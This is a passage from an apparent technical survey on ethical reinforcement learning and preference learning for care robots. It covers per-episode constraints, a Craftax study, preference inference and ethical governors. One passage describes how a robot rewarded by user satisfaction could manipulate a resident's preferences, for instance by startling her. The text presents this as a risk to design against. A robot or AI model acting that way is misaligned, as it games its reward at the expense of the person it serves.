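Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that a constrained process can't express an order among objectives, whereas ethical embedding can. This seems too strong when there are only two objectives. A designer could first work out the highest possible ethical return, then require the robot to reach it while maximising the individual return. This would produce the same ethical-optimal policy. Unlike ethical embedding, a constrained process also lets the designer require less than the maximum ethical return, which is useful when some harm is tolerable.

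### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

The coin-tossing robot reports in half its episodes and records in the other half. It averages 0.5 for both wellbeing and autonomy, compared with 0.4 for both when the robot reminds again. But autonomy is 0.1 in every episode where it reports, which is below a floor of 0.3. The policy is therefore acceptable if the floor applies to average autonomy, but not if it applies to each episode.

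Let **G** be the list of returns from one episode and u the utility function. The *scalarised expected return*, or SER, averages first:

SER = u(E[**G**]).

The *expected scalarised return*, or ESR, applies the utility function to each episode and then averages:

ESR = E[u(**G**)].

Take a utility function that equals the wellbeing score if autonomy is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | SER | ESR |
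|---|---|---|
| Report half the time, record half the time | u(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Remind again | u(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixed policy scores best under SER. A robot that maximised SER would report even more often, three times out of four, because its average autonomy would then be exactly 0.3 and its average wellbeing 0.7. Under ESR, reminding again scores best by a wide margin.

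If u is a weighted sum, SER and ESR are always equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A designer who uses only weights therefore can't express a preference for steady behaviour over an erratic mixture with the same average. The Lagrangian method has the same limitation, since it controls an average cost with a linear penalty.

A robot that maximizes ESR can still breach the floor, because ESR is an average of scores. For example, another policy might score (0.5, 0.5) in nine episodes out of ten and (0.9, 0.1), which breaches the floor, in the tenth. Its ESR is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, which is higher than the 0.4 for reminding her again. If a breach scored −1 instead of 0, the policy's ESR would fall to 0.35 and the robot would remind her again. The designer must therefore set the score for a breach low enough that good episodes can't offset it.

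### A comparison in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. Their agents were not robots and had no users. They played Craftax, a computer game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to survive. In each of three dilemmas, the agent can in principle score more by doing something the researchers count as a violation:

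- In No Killing, it kills a harmless animal for food, although it could grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, it cuts more than eight units of wood in an episode.
- In Proportional Force, it kills a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

The researchers compared four training methods. One deducted 10 points for each violation, in some versions also ending the episode after the first or fourth. Another used a weighted sum with five different ethical weights. The third was the Lagrangian method with four different limits on the average number of violations. The last used ESR with a utility function close to

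u = g(v) × R − ρv,

where R is the game return, v is the number of violations in the episode and ρ is a small charge for each one. The factor g(v) acts as a gate. It is almost 1 while the agent is within its limit and almost 0 once it exceeds it. With a limit of one violation, a charge of 1 and a return of 34, an episode with one violation has a utility of about 33, while one with two has about −2.

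The agent learns from this function by receiving a reward at each step equal to the change in u since the previous step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, so the agent gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end. Its input must also include its running totals, because the right action depends on how much of the limit it has used.

All the methods used the same network and a billion training steps per run. The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run. They then tested every agent in the same environment, which counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode. Each setting produced about 2,400 complete episodes.

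On averages, the methods were hard to tell apart. In No Killing, an unconstrained agent scored about 37 and killed an animal in 95% of episodes. Bringing violations close to zero lowered the return to about 31 or 32 with every method. The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues compared individual episodes for agents with similar returns:

| Agent in No Killing | Mean return | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with more than one | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
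|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, limit of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The ESR agent kept to its limit in 99.6% of episodes. Its return was 2.9 points lower than the unconstrained agent's, while the Lagrangian agent's was 2.7 points lower. The 0.2-point gap between the ESR and Lagrangian agents is well within the uncertainty of three runs.

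To test whether the ESR agent's extra information explained its success, the researchers gave the same running totals to a weighted-sum agent. At a return of 32.5, this agent averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9. Seeing the totals made little difference when the objective gave the agent no reason to stay within a limit in every episode.

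Some of the large gap between ESR and the weighted sum probably comes from the particular weight used in the comparison. Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the weighted-sum agent because its return is a point higher, but agents in this game generally earn more by committing more violations. With a heavier weight and a lower return, the worst tenth fell from 2.20 to 1.18.

The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is closer in return, at 1.04 ± 0.07 against 1.14 ± 0.03. The researchers found the difference statistically significant, although these ranges just meet. The Lagrangian agent also committed slightly fewer violations overall, about 0.5 per episode against 0.56. ESR did better only at avoiding killing a second animal in the same episode. Whether that should count for more than the total number of violations depends on why the designer set a limit of one.

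In Sustainability, the ESR and Lagrangian agents had similar returns of about 34.5, but the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations under ESR and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. The ESR agents exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agents. However, training collapsed in one run, and a strong ethical weight gave better averages than either method. The researchers learned little about the main question from Proportional Force, because even unconstrained agents almost never attacked from a distance.

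Allowing more violations did not help the ESR agent either. When the researchers raised its limit in No Killing from one to two and then four, its mean return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2, while violations in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. They suggest that most of the temptation lies in the first violation. A care robot's designer should check that a looser limit benefits the user before allowing it.

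The team also tried fitting the utility function to examples that they had ranked by their own rule. The fitted function worked about as well as the one they wrote by hand when the examples included many violations. In Proportional Force, the worst example episode contained only one violation, and the fitted function scored three violations as better than one when returns were high. Examples of good behaviour alone may not teach a robot how bad serious misconduct is.

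Singh and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. All their results come from one game, and the margins of error are wide because they did only three runs. Their training method slightly miscounts future rewards, which can change the return by three or four points. Their definition of disproportionate force considers only distance, so killing an archer shooting from far away counts as a violation. Detecting a violation would also be much harder in a care home than in a game.

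### Harm over a day, a month or a year

ESR protects the resident only within an episode, so choosing the episode's length is an ethical decision. If each medication cycle is a separate episode, a robot limited to one report per cycle could report her every day for a year. A longer episode would catch this, but it might let the robot put all its pressure on her in one morning.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected problems in which harm depends on several timescales at once. For example, a burst of toxic exposure can injure someone immediately, while smaller doses may do damage only after they add up. Besides scalarised expected returns (SER), which suits long-run averages, and expected scalarised returns (ESR), which suits a single episode, they describe a third criterion that applies the utility function at every step.

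Their example is a monthly work schedule for three people who handle toxic substances. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's daily dose is roughly (1 − skill) × toxicity, with some random variation. The utility functions use a threshold of about 25 for the daily dose and 400 for the monthly dose.

Giving the most toxic task to the most skilled worker, and so on down the list, produces daily doses of about 17.5, 10 and 8. All three are below the daily threshold, but over 30 days the most skilled worker accumulates about 525, well above the monthly threshold. The agent that evaluated each day separately chose this fixed schedule. The ESR agent rotated the workers and kept their monthly doses near 400, though their daily doses sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. The SER agent protected the two most skilled workers and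 exposed the third to much more.

Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together, hoping to satisfy all three. The resulting agent gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did. They take this as a sign that the problem has no safe solution and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. They also suggest that the agent could do well on some utilities by neglecting another.

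Another cause may be that each utility adds up the workers' scores, so two safe workers' scores can partly offset an unsafe worker's. Considering several periods doesn't correct that. A robot that serves several residents needs a separate limit for each, or it may meet its overall target by repeatedly pestering the resident who complains least.

The experiment is a proof of concept from a workshop, run with three random seeds. It used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, which may account for some of the differences. The dose arithmetic doesn't depend on the algorithms, though, and it shows that a schedule can be safe every day but unsafe over a month.

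### When harms offset each other

Some burdens do offset each other. If the robot calls care workers five times on Monday and once on Tuesday, the quiet day largely makes up for the busy one, so the home mostly needs to know the average. Singh and colleagues consider an average the right target in such cases, and the Lagrangian method the simplest good choice. The designer can set a limit that staff understand, such as an average of three calls a day, and the robot learns the penalty during training.

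Breaking a resident's confidence on Monday is different, because leaving her alone on Tuesday doesn't undo it. If the designer will tolerate a small number of such harms, ESR with a limit per episode is a better choice, provided the penalty for exceeding the limit is high enough. The episode should last as long as the harm takes to build up, which might be a week for reports and a month or more for missed blood pressure tablets. If several periods matter, the robot's state must include a running total for each.

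If the designer will tolerate no violations, the choice of criterion matters much less. A count of violations can't be negative, so if its average is zero, it is zero in practically every episode. The game results fit this, since all the methods could bring violations in No Killing close to zero with a similar loss of return. For a designer with zero tolerance, a penalty large enough to meet Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' condition would be simpler than ESR.

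A trained robot may still exceed its limit sometimes. The ESR agent kept to its limit in 99.6% of episodes, and a care robot that did the same in medication cycles would exceed its limit about four times a year for a resident with three cycles a day. That rate may be acceptable for unwanted reports about painkillers. It is far too high for failures to call anyone about missed insulin, so the designer should add a separate check there that can overrule the learned policy.

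## Learning what the user prefers

A robot that stays within its ethical limits can still help in many acceptable ways, and people differ about which they prefer. One resident wants her robot to hurry across the room with her glasses, while her neighbour wants a robot that moves slowly and keeps its distance. Since designers can't train a new policy for every resident, or retrain it whenever she changes her mind, they can train one policy that accepts different weights for goals such as speed and distance, then work out each user's weights from her choices, demonstrations or words.

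### One policy for many weights

A *weight-conditioned* policy, written π(a | s, **w**), takes as input the state and a list of weights **w**, one for each objective. In a typical version, the training program draws new weights at the start of each episode and rewards the robot with the weighted sum of its scores on the objectives, so the robot practises being hurried in one episode and cautious in the next. After training, changing **w** changes the robot's behaviour without further learning.

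De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built such a policy for a wheeled robot that has to get past a person to reach a goal. A core reward for progress towards the goal, with a penalty of 1,000 points for a collision, always has a weight of one. The user can divide a further weight of one among three objectives:

- *Distance* penalises the robot for coming within two metres of the person, by up to 10 points a step at 0.3 metres.
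- *Efficiency* costs 10 points for every step the robot takes.
- *Demonstration* penalises it for departing from a style of driving that someone has shown it.

The third objective is for styles that are hard to express in a formula. De Heuvel's group used a scripted pattern instead of real users' demonstrations: the robot drives straight at the person, turns one metre away, circles them and heads for the goal. Demonstrations don't come with a ranking, so the group created one using an imitator trained on 1,000 versions of the pattern with different obstacles. They made the imitator act at random up to 20% of the time and ranked the less random runs higher, assuming they were better. A reward model then learned from these rankings.

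The researchers tested 33 settings of the weights in 100 simulated runs each. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 runs, while two simpler policies that also took weights as input succeeded in about 45% and 55% of runs. With all the adjustable weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a robot trained on the core reward alone. Two real robots also avoided collisions, even when a person walked towards them, which had never happened in training, but they followed the preferences less closely in that situation.

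These tests had no users, so they show that the robot follows its weights but not that anyone likes the result. At 95% confidence, 3,300 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as about one in 1,100. At that rate, a robot that makes 50 trips a day would collide about once every three weeks. When de Heuvel and colleagues told the robot to keep away from the person, it drove closer to obstacles, so a preference that looks harmless can reduce the safety margin.

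*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues) earlier used a similar policy for a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. Its five objectives were saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. The weights on these objectives affected how often the robot succeeded. It found the object in 50% of runs when safety had priority and in 68% when exploring the house did, so a cautious user's robot would fail more often.

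Hwang and colleagues illustrate the idea with weights for time, exploration and safety. They suggest (0, 0.3, 0.7) when a child has just fallen asleep and (1, 0, 0), which gives safety no weight, when the user is in a hurry. That may do no harm in a simulator, but a care robot's designer should not let a user remove the weight on safety to save time. De Heuvel's fixed core reward is better in this respect, though a fixed weight only discourages collisions and doesn't set a limit on them.

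Because these policies use weighted sums, they can't reach the compromise in the medication dilemma either. A slider between wellbeing and autonomy would let the resident choose only between a robot that always reports her and one that never does.

### What one choice reveals

Few people can say whether they want 0.6 or 0.7 of the weight on speed. It is easier to watch two behaviours and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects that choice to the weights. If **A** and **B** are the lists of scores for two behaviours, the probability that the user chooses A is

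P(A over B) = e^(**w**·**A**) / (e^(**w**·**A**) + e^(**w**·**B**)),

where **w**·**A** is the weighted sum of A's scores. The user is more likely to choose the behaviour with the higher sum, but the model allows for some inconsistency. If the sums are equal, the probability is one half.

Suppose A scores (0.8, 0.3) on speed and distance kept, and B scores (0.4, 0.9). The robot considers two possibilities for a new resident:

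| Her weights on speed and distance | Sum for A | Sum for B | Probability that she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.475 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The robot starts with even odds and she chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the second set of weights rises to only 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.475), or about 54%. It would take about 15 choices of A in a row to bring the belief to 90%. A resident who really had the second set of weights would rarely give 15 such answers, because under the model she would choose B 45% of the time.

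The result depends heavily on the scale. If the designer scores the same behaviours from 0 to 10, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.88, and a single answer raises the belief to about 77%. By choosing a scale, the designer makes an assumption about how consistent people are. If the scale is too large, the robot will draw firm conclusions from an accidental answer.

Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, to measure how closely each estimate matched weights chosen by experts. Five people then saw a scenario with two runs of the robot and picked the run that better suited the scenario. Guessing would match the intended run half the time.

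| What the user provides | Similarity to experts' weights | Runs matched to the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 choices between single runs | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 25 choices between groups of two runs | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 choices between groups of five runs | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| One instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60.0% |

All the runs in a group came from the same weights, which made the difference between the groups easier to see. With single runs, the researchers needed 500 choices to reach a similarity of 0.90.

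The similarity scores are weaker than they look, because a robot that learned nothing and gave all five objectives equal weight would score at least 0.45. It would score 0.63 if the experts had split their weight equally between two objectives. By that standard, learning from 50 ordinary choices did worse than learning nothing, and the instruction helped little. The best method matched 65% of runs, a modest gain over chance, and that result comes from only five people.

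### Questions that people find worth answering

A robot can learn faster by choosing its questions well, but the most informative questions may annoy the person answering them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, looked for a method that would let the robot learn quickly without annoying the user. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulations and reports the same user study.

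They started from two existing methods. *Information gain* picks behaviours that the user can tell apart but that the robot rates about equally, so her ranking resolves as much uncertainty as possible. As the robot's estimate approaches her true preference, the behaviours it rates about equally also score near zero by her standards. She keeps seeing mediocre options and may conclude that the robot isn't learning from her rankings. The other method, *CMA-ES*, draws behaviours at random from around a central guess and moves the guess towards the ones she ranks highly. The options improve but become so alike that she struggles to rank them.

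The new method, CMA-ES-IG, draws a large batch of behaviours as CMA-ES does, sorts them into clusters and shows the user one from the middle of each cluster, so the options improve over time but remain distinct. The robot treats her ranking of three behaviours as two choices, the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, and updates its belief about her preferences with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model.

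In simulations with 100 artificial users, each giving 30 rankings, the most accurate method depended on how many features described a behaviour. With four features, information gain had an average similarity to the true preferences of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, the averages were 0.37 for information gain and 0.52 for CMA-ES-IG. Information gain also took more than six seconds to prepare each question with 32 features, while CMA-ES-IG took about 0.005 seconds.

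In the user study, 14 people aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. They also taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to look happy, sad and angry. Each person tried all three methods in both tasks, without knowing which was which, and spent about five minutes on each attempt.

| Method | Ease of use (0 to 8) | How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | Average rank (2 is best) |
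|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, although its lead over information gain on ease of use was not statistically significant. The behaviours in these tasks had only four or six features. With about that many features, information gain was more accurate in the basic simulation, and the two methods differed little in simulated robot tasks. The users may therefore have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. That method could still be a good choice in a care home, because a resident who sees no progress will probably stop answering.

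Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were a convenience sample of university students. Watching three nine-second handovers and dragging them into order may be harder for someone with a tremor or poor memory. The study also measured what people thought of the teaching, because true preferences can't be observed directly. A high rating for adaptation means that the robot seemed to improve, but it may not have come closer to what the person wanted.

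### Asking only about dilemmas

Asking users to compare behaviours works for handing over a cup, but a resident would find it strange to rank three ways of dealing with her missed tablets without a particular case in mind. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin's *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* describes a system that questions the user without using weights. It handles easy situations by itself and consults her only when values conflict.

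The system first explores many actions and learns the return of each one on every ethical objective. It divides each return by the highest theoretically possible return to get a satisfaction score from 0 to 1. The user sets minimum scores and can allow alternatives, such as 0.6 on both of two objectives, or 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other. The system takes an action that meets these minimums if there is one, and otherwise treats the situation as a dilemma.

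The system then removes near-duplicates and actions that others dominate, and shows her the rest. She picks one and defines the context where it should apply by giving a lower and upper bound for everything the system observes. The system repeats her choice whenever a later dilemma falls within those bounds.

In the medication dilemma, only reminding again scored at least 0.4 on both wellbeing and autonomy. If the resident's minimum is 0.3 for both values, reminding again passes and the robot does it without asking. If her minimum is 0.5, no option passes and the robot shows her all three. She might choose recording for painkillers when she has missed no more than two doses. A choice like that is much closer to how people talk about such decisions than a weight of 0.7 is.

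Chaput and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of buildings that share electricity, with wellbeing, affordability, equity and sustainability as the values. One of the authors played the user. Over 10,000 time steps, the system prompted the user for a new context 42 times, mostly near the beginning. The filtering reduced 45 candidate actions to about four on average. They acknowledge that the method needs testing with several non-experts. The simulation required the user to set bounds on 11 measurements. The author knew what they all meant, but a resident may not want to set that many.

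A badly defined context could cause serious harm in a care setting. For example, a robot that does not observe which medicine is due will apply a resident's choice about painkillers to her insulin as well. The method also treats the user's judgement as final, which is right for many conflicts among her own values but not for an ethical constraint.

### Norms that several people share

Everyone around a robot shares some of the norms it should learn, such as not knocking over other people's belongings. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns such norms from several people's demonstrations, then has one person settle the remaining disagreements.

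The method has two stages. In the first, inverse reinforcement learning infers a separate reward function for each demonstrator that would explain their behaviour. In the second, the robot trains on a weighted sum of these functions and regularly shows one person two of its own runs to choose between. It uses each choice to update its belief about the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains again. Peschl and colleagues rescale the learned rewards before this stage so that a single choice can't rule out most of the possible weights.

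They tested it in small grid worlds with artificial demonstrators and answers. In one, the robot had to fight a fire but could also rescue six people, which its original reward did not count. It used 50 demonstrations to learn the value of rescuing people. After 25 questions, it saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 steps on the fire. A robot using a standard method that learns one reward from choices alone saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 answers.

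In another world, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned floors, and both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers then gave 25 malicious answers, always favouring the run with more broken vases. The robot still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both reward functions penalised breakages and combining two penalties with non-negative weights can't produce a reward.

This protection depends on every part of the sum. When it included a hand-written reward for delivering packages that took no account of vases, the robot broke more vases as that reward's weight increased. Real answers would also be less reliable than the artificial ones, and making 10% of the answers random sharply increased the gap between the robot's behaviour and the intended preferences.

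Shared norms can also be bad. Suppose the robot learns from three care workers who all enter bedrooms without knocking. However the resident adjusts the weights, she may never get a robot that knocks, for the same reason that the malicious answers failed. Residents should therefore give demonstrations too, and someone still has to decide whose answers settle the conflicts.

### From spoken wishes to weights

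Most users would rather just tell the robot what they want. ChatGPT's estimates in Hwang's tests were mediocre, but they needed only one sentence from the user. De Heuvel's group has since built a fuller system. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use language models to set the weights of the navigation policy described above. The work happens in three steps:

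1. A model that can interpret images describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects nearby and whether anyone is present.
2. A language model turns what the user says into a rule in plain English, tied to a context, and adds it to a stored list or updates an earlier rule.
3. A second language model reads the scene and the rules and produces the weights.

A user might say "move more slowly in dim lighting", and the robot would slow down whenever a model classed the light as low. Language models are too slow to steer a robot and sometimes produce false information, so a trained policy controls all of its movement. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are not negotiable, and the model that writes the rules has instructions not to add any that conflict with these requirements.

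Sethuraman and colleagues evaluated the components separately, ran a user study and drove real robots through several indoor environments. They report that the system reliably captures what users intend, produces consistent weights and adapts the robot's behaviour to the context, but they call the framework preliminary. The weights need to be consistent, but consistency alone is weak evidence that they are correct, because a model that misread a request the same way every time would also be consistent.

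The stored rules are probably the most useful part for a care home. A resident or her daughter can read "keep two metres away in the bedroom" and correct it, which they couldn't do with a list of weights. The robot could also read each new rule back before storing it. Otherwise "leave me alone", said in a bad moment, might become a permanent rule that keeps the robot away when she needs it.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer writes the reward for the task, and a language model writes code for an additional reward that reflects the user's preference. This allows for preferences that the designer never anticipated, such as the order in which the robot does its chores. The code must list each component of the additional reward separately so that an engineer can inspect it. But the additional reward can still outweigh the original one. A model that can only adjust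 three weights can express fewer preferences, but it can also do less damage if it misinterprets the user.

### Which wishes the user can set freely

The user should have the final word on a preference if every setting the robot offers for it keeps within the robot's ethical constraints. The choice then concerns only the robot's manner, and she should be able to change it at any time without giving a reason. The same preference can pass this test in one place and fail it in another. For example, the robot's speed is a matter of taste in the user's own room, but it affects safety in a corridor full of people using walking frames. The table applies the test to a resident who has agreed with staff that the robot reports missed insulin but only records missed painkillers.

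| What she says | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| "Come closer when you hand me things." | Come closer, down to a fixed minimum distance |
| "Stop sounding so cheerful." | Change its voice |
| "Remind me after breakfast." | Move the reminder if the prescription allows it |
| "Don't mention the painkillers again." | Stop reminding her and record the doses |
| "Hurry up in the corridor." | Speed up only when nobody else is there |
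| "Don't tell anyone about my insulin." | Explain that it will still report, and offer to raise her request with staff |

The robot shouldn't ignore the last request, even though it isn't a preference about manner, because it may be the first sign that she no longer accepts the agreement. A system that converts every remark into weights would lose this information, because it could at most report her slightly less often.

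A designer can enforce the distinction between preferences and ethical constraints by limiting what the learning component can change. If it can set only speed, distance and tone, a misheard sentence or a biased sample of choices can't stop the robot from sending a report. The user's wishes about how much control to keep need separate treatment because they concern who decides, not how the robot behaves.

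### Wishes that change, and wishes that the robot changes

Hwang and colleagues assume that a user's preferences stay constant. The simple Bayesian update also relies on this assumption, so the robot adapts slowly when a user changes her mind. In the earlier example, 15 choices of A gave the robot 90% confidence that the resident cared mostly about speed. If she then has a fall and wants the robot to keep its distance, she would have to choose B about 14 times to bring it back to even odds. At one question a day, the robot would keep rushing past her for two weeks, even though she had become afraid of it.

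One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. If the robot mixes its 90% belief with the original 50%, in proportions of four to one, its confidence falls to 82% and ten choices are enough. But a resident whose wishes haven't changed must then keep repeating them. It is usually better to let her correct the rule directly, as Sethuraman's system allows.

An apparent change in preference may also be a difference in context that the robot has missed. Chaput and colleagues give the example of people who can't stand the cold and might put their wellbeing ahead of ecology in winter. Similarly, a resident may want more help on days when her arthritis is bad. A robot that averages over good and bad days will give her the wrong amount of help on both. Chaput and colleagues suggest that a system could eventually learn people's values from their everyday behaviour, but they question whether anyone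 would want a machine that watches everything they do.

Preferences that people have adapted to poor options are harder to detect. A resident who is used to rushed care workers may always choose the fastest handover because she has learned not to take up anyone's time. Her answers could be consistent, so asking more questions would only make the robot more certain that she prefers speed. The Bradley–Terry model cannot reveal the problem because it uses only the difference between the options on offer, so if both are bad, the robot learns only which is less bad.

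The robot shouldn't overrule her, since an adapted wish is still hers and an outsider may be wrong about where it came from. It can offer something she hasn't had recently, such as a week of slower help or a trip to the garden, and let her go back if she prefers. CMA-ES-IG would be unlikely to generate such an option late in its search, because by then it is looking near the behaviours she has already ranked highly.

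A robot can also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. Suppose its reward is the weighted sum for its behaviour, calculated with the user's current weights. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), behaviour B earns 0.65. If she comes to care only about distance, the same behaviour earns 0.9. The robot could therefore raise its reward by making her care more about distance, for example by startling her occasionally, without serving her any better.

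Hwang's training method avoids this incentive. The program draws the weights at random and keeps them fixed for the whole episode, so the robot can't change them and doesn't learn to try. The incentive returns if a designer lets the robot keep learning in the home with the user's satisfaction as its reward. Scoring the robot by the weights the user had last month would reduce the incentive, but it would also penalise the robot for respecting a genuine change of mind.

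A safer design separates the component that estimates the resident's preference weights from the one that receives rewards, and saves a dated record of the estimates. If the estimates drift steadily towards whatever is easiest for the robot, a care worker should ask the resident about the change.

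## Deciding by explicit rules, duties and past cases

A robot that has learned sensible trade-offs and its user's tastes can still act unacceptably in situations that were rare in its training. Some designers therefore move ethical decisions from the learned policy to a separate component that people can read and correct without retraining the robot. They may write the component's rules by hand, derive them from cases on which ethicists agree, or have the robot compare each new situation with cases an expert has already judged.

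### Ethical governors

An *ethical governor* checks a robot's proposed actions and blocks or ranks them before the robot acts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the idea for armed robots, with a governor that suppresses or modifies an attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Winfield and colleagues later proposed a *consequence engine*, which simulates the likely outcome of each possible action and filters the actions by safety and ethical rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which traces this line of work, also credits Dennis and colleagues with methods for formally verifying a governor's decisions.

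In a care home, a learned policy might propose reporting a missed dose, and the governor could reject the report because the medicine is only a painkiller. The policy would then propose its next choice. Engineers can test the governor by itself, and it stays the same when they update the policy. But a governor of this kind can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If the policy never proposes asking the resident whether her tablets make her ill, the governor can't make the robot ask.

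*Mechanical Conscience* points out another limit of governors: they evaluate single actions or short plans. A governor could approve 30 reminders in one day because each is harmless by itself. The paper proposes a running measure of how far the robot's conduct has departed from what is acceptable. A designer could get some of the same benefit by giving an ordinary governor a daily count of reminders.

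For robots that handle objects, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check against symbolic rules. The estimate might catch a hazard that no rule covers, but the robot then again depends partly on learning.

### The Andersons' seven duties

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argue that ethics should do more than veto actions, because correct behaviour also includes trying to bring about good outcomes. Their robot therefore uses an ethical principle to choose among all its significant actions, including charging its battery. They adopt the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, each binding unless another overrides it. Ross's followers rely on intuition to decide which duty prevails in a particular case, but the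 Andersons try to learn a general principle from such cases.

Their eldercare robot can charge, remind a patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for another task. It describes its situation with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused her medicine. A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist provided, turns these facts into a score for each action on seven duties. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for a high degree of satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues give these scores for two of the actions:

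| Duty | Charge | Remind | Remind minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Stay ready for work | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the differences would cancel out and the robot would have no reason to prefer either action. The Andersons' principle uses ten clauses instead. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) lists them in full. Each clause gives a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

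The deciding clause has the minimums (1, −3, 0, −2, −4, −4, 0), in the order of the table. It favours an action that is at least one degree better at honouring commitments, as long as it is no more than three degrees worse for readiness, no more than two degrees worse for doing good, and no worse for harm or immobility. Reminding meets all these conditions when compared with charging. No clause favours charging over reminding, because charging is two degrees worse at honouring commitments and every clause limits that loss to one degree at most. The robot therefore reminds the patient.

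A minimum of −4 sets no limit, because scores between −2 and +2 can't differ by more than four. This clause therefore lets a kept commitment outweigh any loss of autonomy. Another clause lets a one-degree reduction in harm outweigh any loss of autonomy.

Suppose the patient now refuses her medicine and the battery is full. Liao and colleagues score warning her and notifying an overseer the same on every duty except autonomy, where notifying is one degree worse. The robot therefore warns her first, and notifies the overseer if she ignores the warning. None of the ten facts identifies the medicine, so the robot would respond the same way to a patient who refuses a painkiller as to one who refuses insulin.

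### Learning the principle from agreed cases

The Andersons' program GenEth learns a principle from pairs of actions for which ethicists agree on the better one. In one example, notifying an overseer scores +1 for minimising harm and −1 for autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. If the ethicists prefer notifying, its scores minus those for not notifying, (2, −2), become a positive case that the principle must accept, and the reverse, (−2, 2), becomes a negative case that it must reject.

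The program starts with a principle that accepts every comparison, then raises the minimums until the principle accepts all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. When ethicists give different answers to two cases with identical scores, they have to identify a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing feature. This is useful because it makes people say how the cases differ.

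For medication reminders, GenEth produced a simpler principle with three duties. The robot should notify an overseer if doing so meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least one degree better for preventing harm.
- It is at least three degrees better for the patient's benefit.
- It is no more than one degree worse for harm, three degrees worse for benefit and one degree worse for autonomy.

When a patient clearly refuses, notifying scores −1 for autonomy and leaving her alone scores +1. The difference is −2, so the last condition fails. A moderate benefit of two degrees would not justify a report, but any recognised harm would. In the medication dilemma, the robot's decision about a blood pressure tablet depends on whether someone has classed one missed tablet as harmful. If so, the robot treats the tablet exactly like insulin, because one degree of harm is enough to justify a report.

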